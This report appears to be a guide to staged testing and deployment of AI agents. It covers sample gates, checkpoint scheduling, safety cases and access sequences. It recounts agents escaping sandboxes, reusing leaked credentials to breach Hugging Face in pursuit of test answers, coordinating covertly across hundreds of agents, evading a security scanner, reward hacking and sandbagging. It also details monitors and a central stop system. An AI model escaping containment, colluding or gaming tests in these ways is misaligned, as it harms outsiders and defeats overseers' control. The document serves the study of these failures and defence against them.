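If the agent commits a serious violation, the team fixes the cause and repeats the gate with new tasks. To allow one violation in ordinary work, the team must decide beforehand and use 950 bugs instead of 600 to keep the bound at 0.5%.

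An agent that passes may handle 1,800 real reports at this stage, three times the number in the ordinary test. Passing doesn't rule out about nine serious violations among those reports, so the team must be confident that its permission checks and the engineer would stop them from doing harm. If not, the team should shrink the stage or improve those protections first.

Any of these events returns the agent to the sandbox:

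- **A serious violation.** The team pauses every copy of the agent immediately, and the count of clean runs restarts at zero after the fix.
- **More than 30 wrong patches in a block of 200 reports.** If the true rate is still 10%, chance alone would cause this in about 1% of blocks.
- **A violation that the scoring missed.** An engineer reads 50 randomly chosen runs each week to look for these.
- **A change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions.** The agent returns to real reports once it has passed the tests affected by the change.
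- **An unfamiliar kind of report.** If a type of bug makes up more than 5% of the real work but had fewer than 100 test runs, the team tests more of that type. The agent may continue with the other reports in the meantime.

The first rule is so strict that even an agent that commits a serious violation only once in 10,000 runs would have about a one-in-six chance of returning to the sandbox during this stage. That seems reasonable while the agent is new, but the rule would not be practical over a million runs, when the same agent would commit about 100 violations. By then, the team would need to set a maximum rate of attempted violations and rely on permissions enforced by code to keep each attempt from doing harm.

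## When during model development should safety tests run?

The gate for the bug-fixer tests an agent built around a finished model. The model's developers had to decide much earlier when to stop and examine it. Problems are easy to fix before training begins, but there is no model to test yet. Just before release, the model is complete, but it may already have run code for months, first in training and then for employees.

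### Test points from training to release

A developer can test at five main points. One of them is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training.

| Test point | What it can reveal | What it comes too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Leaks in the sandbox, scoring that a model can cheat, gaps in monitoring | Harm from earlier models and smaller trial runs |
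| At checkpoints during the run | New abilities and bad habits as they develop | Anything the model did since the last checkpoint |
| Before internal use | Whether the model stays within its instructions when it has employees' tools | Escapes or attacks during training |
| Before release | How the complete product copes with hostile users | Harm from agents that employees already use |
| After a new scaffold or tool appears | Abilities that the same model gains without more training | Misuse by people who found the improvement first |

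Before a training run, the developer mostly tests the training setup. In reinforcement learning, programs called graders score the model's behaviour to determine its reward. If a grader gives full marks to a bug fix that deletes the failing test, the model will learn to delete tests. OpenAI recommends that agents and people search the training data for such flaws, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes, since an older model may be too weak to find the vulnerabilities.

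Checkpoint tests matter because a model's behaviour can change during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning went on. A clean result from the first week of such a run is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in the last week. Checkpoint tests can also show when other tests are becoming less informative. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI advises developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a threshold that blocks further progress. OpenAI also measures during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

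Internal use also tests a model, because employees give it real work that nobody designed as an evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and restored limited access after improving the model and its monitoring. For Astra, a later model, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. That order makes sense to me because the evaluation catches the failures people already know about, and limited use can then reveal others.

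A test can also cause harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers therefore need to have containment in place before the first test with tools, however early that test comes.

Developers have traditionally brought in outside testers around release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints before deployment since GPT-4, and the tests for GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Tests at this stage can still stop a release, but they can't undo anything the model has already done inside the company.

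### How far apart should checkpoints be?

Developers can schedule safety tests by the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for testing for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for more efficient training methods.

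*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defended these short intervals with the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Fivefold is 2.3 doublings, so a developer who tested at every doubling would run at least two tests during the change, while one who tested at every tenfold increase could run none during it.

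But compute doublings are unevenly spread over time. In a 12-week run at a steady pace, the last three fall at weeks 3, 6 and 12, which leaves six weeks without a test just when the model is most capable. The rule may also miss reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model can learn to use tools or cheat a grader. If this phase adds 30% to the total compute, it doesn't trigger a test unless the developer's adjustment gives it extra weight. Developers should therefore also schedule tests by date and by training phase.

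### The scaffold problem

A better scaffold can raise a model's score without more training compute. On Kim and colleagues' finance tasks, a safety tester who tried only the single agent would have badly underestimated what a centralised team of agents built on the same model could do.

Before agents became common, researchers had noticed that AI systems can become more capable without further training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed gains from methods such as better prompting, tools and scaffolds, and expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Tests scheduled by training compute can miss these gains. If a scaffold added after the last test is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, the system has advanced by the equivalent of two doublings without any training.

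Safety tests have had to change to account for agents. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and just asked them questions. A model that can't describe a security flaw when asked might still find it if it can run the program, read the error and try again fifty times.

Testers use good elicitation to try to close this gap before users do. Suppose they want to know whether the bug-fixer's model could break into login systems. They would give it strong tools and many attempts, use a version that doesn't refuse, and improve the scaffold on one set of tasks before scoring it on another. They would also check why attempts failed. If the agent solves 30 of 100 tasks, but 20 of its failures come from a tool that timed out and 10 from refusals, the 30% score is too low. If the agent solved half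 of those 30 failed tasks after the testers fixed these problems, its score would rise to 45%.

OpenAI's tests of Astra show how much work safety testing can take. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known vulnerabilities. The researchers worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system. The published results come from a version with wider cybersecurity access than ordinary users get, which is the right version for measuring capability.

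Elicitation still gives only a lower limit on a model's ability. A model may underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging and which OpenAI listed in 2025 as a subject for further research. More often, users get more out of a model because they spend longer on it than the testers could. A developer therefore needs to retest when a much better scaffold appears, and to allow a safety margin for scaffolds it hasn't seen.

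### A margin for the time between tests

The developer also has to allow for progress before the next test. Suppose the length of task that agents can complete doubles every d months. After d months it has grown by a factor of 2, after 2d months by a factor of 4, and t months contain t/d doublings. Therefore:

growth between tests = 2^(t/d)

Assuming d is four months, a six-month gap allows growth by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Estimates of d depend on the models, tasks and success rate used, so the table also includes a faster and a slower trend.

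| Time between tests | d = 3 months | d = 4 months | d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 16.0 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

The margin also has to cover better scaffolds and the time it takes to build safeguards. Let L be the task length measured today, g the gain expected from better scaffolds, and b the number of months needed to put new safeguards in place. The developer can wait t months only if:

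L × g × 2^((t + b)/d) is below the limit

Suppose a developer decides that it needs stronger security before a model can do 40-hour hacking tasks. The next test is six months away, new safeguards take two months, better scaffolds may add 50%, and d is 4. The growth factor is then 1.5 × 2^(8/4) = 6, so the developer should start work on the safeguards if today's model can handle tasks of about 6.7 hours. If the model can handle 10-hour tasks, the developer has to test again within about three and a half months.

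Measurement error can matter more than any of this. The confidence interval for METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5 to 40 hours, spans three doublings, or a year of progress with d = 4. Excluding the runs with cheating raised the estimate by the equivalent of ten months of progress. Testing more often doesn't remove an error that affects every test in the same way, so a cautious developer would use the upper end of the interval in the formula, and in this example that end is already at the limit.

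The formula also describes a trend across many models, and a single training run can produce a model that is ahead of that trend. A longer task length doesn't always mean more skill at something dangerous. The formula doesn't measure whether a model's behaviour is getting worse, so it can't be used to decide when to run behavioural tests.

### What current rules require

An older edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three developers' policies typically called for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting development if protections were inadequate. The policies have since diverged.

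OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy it. This can work only if somebody tests the model before it reaches the threshold, or at least acts before the result is certain. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability and imposed its strictest security. It confirmed the level on 1 September, so waiting for confirmation would have delayed the stricter protections by 25 days.

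OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to extend the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment.

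In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin's objection that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also says that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a checkpoint test may still give Anthropic good information, but its policy doesn't commit it to stop unilaterally if the result is bad.

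The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses trigger points, the events or intervals that call for a new evaluation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit this code and California law. Under the framework, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", both during development and after deployment. The word "may" leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom over when to test.

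OpenAI later proposed requiring companies across the industry to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

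Perplexity is easy to measure at every checkpoint, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would miss gains from a scaffold for the same reason, since the underlying model stays the same. The other evaluations would therefore have to detect most of what makes an agent more dangerous than the model alone.

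### Safety cases before training continues

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe safety cases as arguments for deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers their use during development, including training and fine-tuning. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal applies safety cases to the decision to start or continue a frontier reinforcement learning run.

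When developers are deciding whether to continue training, the model they are worried about doesn't exist yet, so they can't point to its behaviour as they could before release. They need a safety argument that would hold even if the model turned out badly, which means relying mostly on the sandbox and the monitoring.

OpenAI's guidelines cover three technical areas: how training discourages bad behaviour, how sandboxes contain the model, and how monitors detect problems. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure around them:

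1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
5. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time during the run, training pauses automatically.

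Suppose a team is about to train the bug-fixer's next model. The team claims that no agent can reach the internet during training, and shows that the sandbox blocks outside connections. According to the dissent report, however, the agents download code libraries from an internal store that has internet access. The team then has to test that route or cut it off. OpenAI's guidelines specifically recommend attacking such services.

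The approval can also expire. If someone discovers a vulnerability that undermines the safety case, OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every run that relies on that case. Such a discovery is a better reason to pause than a fixed date, but this works only if people report the flaws they find.

The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so internal and external deployment need their own tests. OpenAI was still implementing the practices when it published them, and it doubts that developers can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Still, even an imperfect written argument gives the dissenter specific claims to challenge.

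### Small runs before large ones

In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it did smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the smaller runs were meant to assess the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

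This is prototype-and-expand applied to training. A small run is useful for exposing faults in the set-up, such as a broken grader or a log that misses some tool calls, because these faults don't depend much on the length of the run. It is less useful for predicting behaviour. The change that Apollo Research describes grew as reinforcement learning went on, so a short run would have shown less of it. A weaker model may also stay in a sandbox only because it can't find a way out. Even two runs with the same settings can produce models that fail in different ways, as D'Amour and colleagues found with smaller models.

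A developer can test the forecast itself before relying on it. Suppose three trial runs use 1/64, 1/32 and 1/16 of the computation planned for the full run:

| Share of the planned computation | Trajectories in which the model tampers with a test |
|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.5% |
| 1/32 | 0.7% |
| 1/16 | 1.0% |
| 1/8 | 1.4% (forecast) |
| Full run | 4% (forecast) |

The rate is multiplied by about 1.4 with each doubling. Before starting the full run, the developer does one at 1/8 of the size. A result near 1.4% would give the forecast some support. A result of 5% would show that the pattern does not hold, at an eighth of the cost of the full run. Even if the forecast is correct at 1/8, something new could appear in the remaining three doublings, so the full run still needs checkpoints.

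*Path to Astra* doesn't compare the results of OpenAI's smaller runs with those of the large one. Such a comparison would be very useful to other developers because it could show which kinds of misbehaviour they can predict from a small run.

OpenAI published a comparison of models on tests that tempt them to attack the surrounding systems. It adapted the tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. Such tests are a good way to check that a known failure hasn't returned. But OpenAI had also trained Astra to respect restrictions of this sort, and Anthropic's experience with its blackmail test suggests that the improvement may not carry over to very different situations.

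### The cost of stopping to test

Tests and safeguards during training take time and computation. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays". Its monitoring system checks the model's internal activity at every token and sends anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the monitored runs.

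Missing a problem is expensive too. Experts told Fortune that the computation OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). This estimate excludes the delays and the damage to other companies. OpenAI had to stop again after another incident in September, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October.

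Some safety tests can be done without pausing training. If a 90-day run has ten checkpoints and each set of tests takes two days, pausing every time adds 20 days. The developer could instead test a copy of each checkpoint while training continues. The results would be two days out of date, which is fine when the model is well below any danger level. It would be sensible to run quick automated tests at every checkpoint and pause for slower expert tests only when a result comes close to a limit. Monitoring still has to be continuous, since an agent can do a lot of damage in two days.

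Competition is harder to deal with. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, and it wants common rules so that careful developers don't fall behind. The argument is reasonable, but such rules would also benefit OpenAI, which has just lost time. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks but said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents.

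### Developers judging their own tests

A developer usually writes the tests, runs them, interprets the results and decides whether to go on. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who could stop a run work for a company that loses money when the run stops. Requiring a dissent report and giving several people a veto make a problem harder to ignore, but those people still all work for the same company.

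OpenAI brought in four outside organisations in November 2026 and announced this in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from the assessors and from reports by thezvi and Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, in training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months. OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview and may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
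| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that its own tests missed | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment evaluations are and what they leave out | Six weeks. It can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

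The assessors can see much that outsiders normally can't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources available, depending on the assessment. Transluce's work, described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is especially useful because it examines how well the tests themselves capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research can also explain publicly what it was unable to assess, so readers should be able to tell whether it found no problem or couldn't check for one.

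These terms fall well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's first assessment concerns a training run that already exists, so it can't inform the decision to start that run.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promises its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, employee-level access, but also pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

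Outside testers have found vulnerabilities that a developer missed. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks after training resumed, the research groups METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. A developer would get the most from such work by inviting testers in before a run starts and waiting for their findings before approving it.

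## In what order should an agent get tools, access and autonomy?

A company that has tested its bug-fixing agent must decide what the agent may do first. The natural order is to start with actions that affect only a sandbox and end with actions that nobody can undo. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed that even the sandbox step can harm outsiders, so the company needs working safeguards before starting.

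### An access sequence for the bug-fixer

Each step in this sequence gives the agent one new kind of authority. The fourth column lists what the team needs, in addition to a numerical gate, before the step begins.

| Step | New authority | New hazard | Evidence needed first | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated tools | Repair copies of old bugs with tools that act only inside a sandbox | The agent gets out of the sandbox or cheats the scoring | Security testers have tried and failed to get out, and someone can stop every run | Stop the runs and delete the sandbox |
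| 2. Read-only access | Read the company's current code and new bug reports | The agent leaks what it reads or follows a hidden instruction | The agent ignores planted instructions and leaves planted fake passwords alone | Remove the access and change any password the agent could have read |
| 3. Proposed changes | Send patches to an engineer | A convincing but faulty patch gets past the engineer | The agent writes good patches for unfamiliar bugs, and engineers catch planted faults | Reject the patch |
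| 4. Reversible actions | Merge patches into a test version of the product | Colleagues build on a bad change before anyone notices it | Engineers have practised restoring the last good version under a normal workload | Restore that version and return to step 3 |
| 5. Irreversible actions with approval | Email customers or delete old accounts once an engineer approves the exact action | Approval becomes a habit | Engineers refuse planted bad requests, and software blocks any action that differs from the approved one | Withdraw the permission and limit the damage, since nobody can undo the action |
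| 6. Irreversible actions without approval | Take a few of those actions alone | A single mistake does its full damage | The agent has a long record at step 5, and software limits the size and speed of its actions | Bring back approval |

Read-only access is riskier than it sounds, because revoking it doesn't recall a password that the agent has already sent to someone. An agent that can read secrets therefore shouldn't also have a route to the internet.

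At step 3, safety depends on the engineer as much as on the agent. Suppose the team slips 40 faulty patches into a month of normal reviews, and the engineer catches 36. At that rate, if the agent sends 200 patches a month and 20 are faulty, the engineer will miss about two.

An action is reversible only if someone can undo it before it has consequences. OpenAI describes an internal test in which a model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model got around its sandbox to do that. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but this didn't undo the disclosure, because other contestants had already seen it and six later record-setting entries cited it.

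A team can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by adding a delay. If accounts the agent deletes stay in a holding area for 30 days, an engineer can restore them during that time, and deleting accounts can move from step 5 to step 4. Emails are harder, since a ten-minute delay helps only if someone reads the message before it goes out.

Many actions should never reach step 6. Suppose one in 500 of the agent's requests at step 5 is harmful, and the engineer misses one in ten of those, so that one request in 5,000 does harm. If the company drops the approval, the rate rises to one in 500. To keep the risk the same, the agent would have to make harmful requests a tenth as often. By the rule of three, the team would need to see 15,000 actions in a row without a harmful one to show that it does.

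### Raising one limit at a time

The six steps mostly concern how reversible the agent's actions are. The team also controls which systems and people the agent can affect, and how many agents run at once. Relaxing all three limits at once is dangerous because their effects multiply.

Suppose a model update introduces a fault that makes every merge harmful until someone notices. The number of faults to repair is roughly:

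agents × merges per hour × hours until someone stops them × products that use the code

Suppose one agent makes two faulty merges an hour for three hours, in code that a single product uses. That leaves six faults. Ten agents would leave 60, and one agent working in code shared by five products would leave 30. Ten agents working in the shared code would leave 300. If those merges also went straight to customers' phones, where the company can't withdraw them, all 300 faults would be permanent.

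Changing the limits separately also makes problems easier to trace, as it does when a team adds tools. The limits need different evidence too, because a team can practice restoring an old version without learning whether ten agents will overwrite each other's work.

The bug-fixer's schedule might look like this:

| Period | What the agent may do | Reach | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Propose patches | Login folder | 1 |
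| February | Merge into the test version | Login folder | 1 |
| March | Merge into the test version | Whole website | 1 |
| April | Merge into the test version | Whole website | 5 |
| May | Release updates with approval | Login folder | 1 |

In May, the team reduces the number of agents and their reach because releasing an update is harder to undo. The other four agents can keep April's limits.

The length of a run should have its own limit. In the OpenAI tests that led to the July incident, agents could become more likely to join the misbehaviour when they were able to do more reasoning. An agent with a clean record on ten-minute repairs should therefore progress gradually to ten-hour repairs.

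### OpenAI's stages and Singapore's principles

OpenAI's three stages, published in November 2026, are defined mainly by who uses a model, whereas the bug-fixer's steps are defined by what the agent can do. OpenAI checks at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access, and it changes which protections it relies on most. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives more detail on internal use.

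| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, if an employee grants access | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' computers and the tools they connect | Alignment and system-level controls, such as filters for dangerous requests and a second model that reviews risky tool calls |

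Models are least trustworthy at the research stage, and their isolation is tightest. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

The largest jump in access comes at internal deployment, when a model that had no internet connection may be able to read employees' messages and use company infrastructure. A review before this jump has to rely on the model's behaviour in a sandbox. Developers could reduce that reliance by dividing internal deployment into smaller steps, for example by letting a model read one team's code for a month before it can change anything. OpenAI already applies extra safeguards to some of its long-running internal agents, which it describes as a combination of sandboxing, automatic review of actions, a separate identity for each agent and detailed records of their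 actions.

Singapore has gathered broader advice. In May 2026, it hosted a meeting of developers, government institutes and academics, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents:

- **While building the agent:** least privilege, traceable identity and auditability.
- **Before and during release:** validated deployment, resilience to attack and stability among multiple agents.
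- **In operation:** assurance while the agent runs, the ability to interrupt it, legible behaviour and human oversight.

The order of the groups supports setting up identities and logs before testing begins, though the principles don't specify which permission an agent should get first. Bengio and colleagues report that practices for systems of many agents are less mature than the others, which is a good reason for the bug-fixer's team to add agents late and slowly. The researchers also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers can do a lot to improve safety without new ones.

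### Taking a model back a step

A developer can reverse a stage, as happened with the OpenAI model that posted its contest entry on GitHub. OpenAI had built the model to work on its own for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It spent an hour looking for a way to publish the entry.

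In another task, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and openly described what it was doing. Individual actions in such a run can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the whole sequence.

OpenAI paused the model's internal use and made four changes:

1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
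2. It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, because models had been getting worse at this as runs went on.
3. It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session.
4. It made the agent's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

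This is encouraging evidence for taking a model back a step, although OpenAI was evaluating its own work. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, and only a timeout prevented damage. In another, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. Both would count as serious violations under the bug-fixer's sample gate.

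thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI for pausing the model but doubted that monitoring could be a lasting solution. If developers use each failure to find the underlying cause, he argues, gradual deployment can work. If they only patch the latest symptom, the model keeps its tendency to get around restrictions while becoming better at it. OpenAI's training on long instructions goes some way towards a cause. The monitor contains the problem without removing it.

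### A test that harmed outsiders

OpenAI published its account of that pause on 20 July 2026, the same day it concluded that other models it had been testing were probably behind an attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had disabled some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full capabilities. The agents escaped their sandbox and used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, trying to find the test's answers. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

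METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that weren't supposed to know about each other coordinated a hack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. One agent issued about a tenth of the assignments. Testing a single agent would not have shown this behaviour, which is another reason to treat the number of agents as a separate limit.

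OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own dates make the gaps clear:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet, and an internal team saw forbidden access and messages between agents | Testing continued in June |
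| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to the test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI didn't detect suspicious internal activity until 19 July |
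| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

The bug-fixer's sample gate would have paused every agent in June, because one serious violation is enough to trigger it. OpenAI's staff did find the activity then, but in July the people responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand why messages between agents mattered. An alert is useful only if the person who receives it knows what it means and has the authority to stop the run.

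Containment also depended too much on a service that every sandbox could reach. Once agents had compromised that service, the sandboxes no longer kept them apart.

The tasks themselves contributed. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that won't give up on an impossible task is left with only methods the developer didn't intend. The bug-fixer's team should remove accidentally impossible tasks from its tests, then deliberately include a few bugs that the agent can't fix with its permissions. The agent should report that it can't fix them.

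Training had made the problem worse. When OpenAI reviewed earlier runs, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during training, and that some of this behaviour had earned rewards. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly steady, but the more serious kind rose sharply. A gate that measured only the overall rate would have missed that change.

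In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the incident to a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight. The public never had access to the model versions involved, so a safety check at public release would have come too late.

Other agents have caused similar problems on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

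### How much did the investigators learn?

METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. OpenAI gave it less freedom than that. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigation to the week of the attack, and let the three researchers into its offices for only a few days. They could therefore say much less about how the behaviour had developed since May.

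They also had far too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found that the models doing the analysis often believed the rogue agents' own explanations, a less sinister problem than lying.

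To prepare for this, the bug-fixer's team could have a different model analyse the records, with engineers checking a random sample. The team should also keep the records where no agent can change them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now recommends storing agents' transcripts in a tamper-proof form.

### What the developers changed

After the July incident, OpenAI shut down the research model and cut its training systems off from the internet. It added separate layers of isolation so that one compromised service would no longer provide a way out. It also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and testing.

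OpenAI also made pausing the default response to a serious alert. In June, staff had needed a reason to stop the test, but under the new rule they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI replayed the July activity to test its new monitoring. The system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have left plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so the replay is weaker evidence of how well it would detect attacks that look different.

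The monitoring got a better test on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity. Detection and response had clearly improved, but the isolation had failed again.

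OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since described Control Room, a central stop system (The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). The software that runs a model requests permission from Control Room before producing an output, and Control Room denies the request if someone has stopped the task. The monitor can also trigger a stop itself. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop until it is working again.

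That last choice is sensible for the bug-fixer too. If its approval service fails, the agent should wait instead of merging without approval, even though waiting will sometimes delay an urgent repair.

OpenAI also had strong models attack the new isolation. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate across tasks that should have been separate. It is much better to find these weaknesses in a deliberate attack than during ordinary training, but they also suggest that the first version of a sandbox is unlikely to be good enough.

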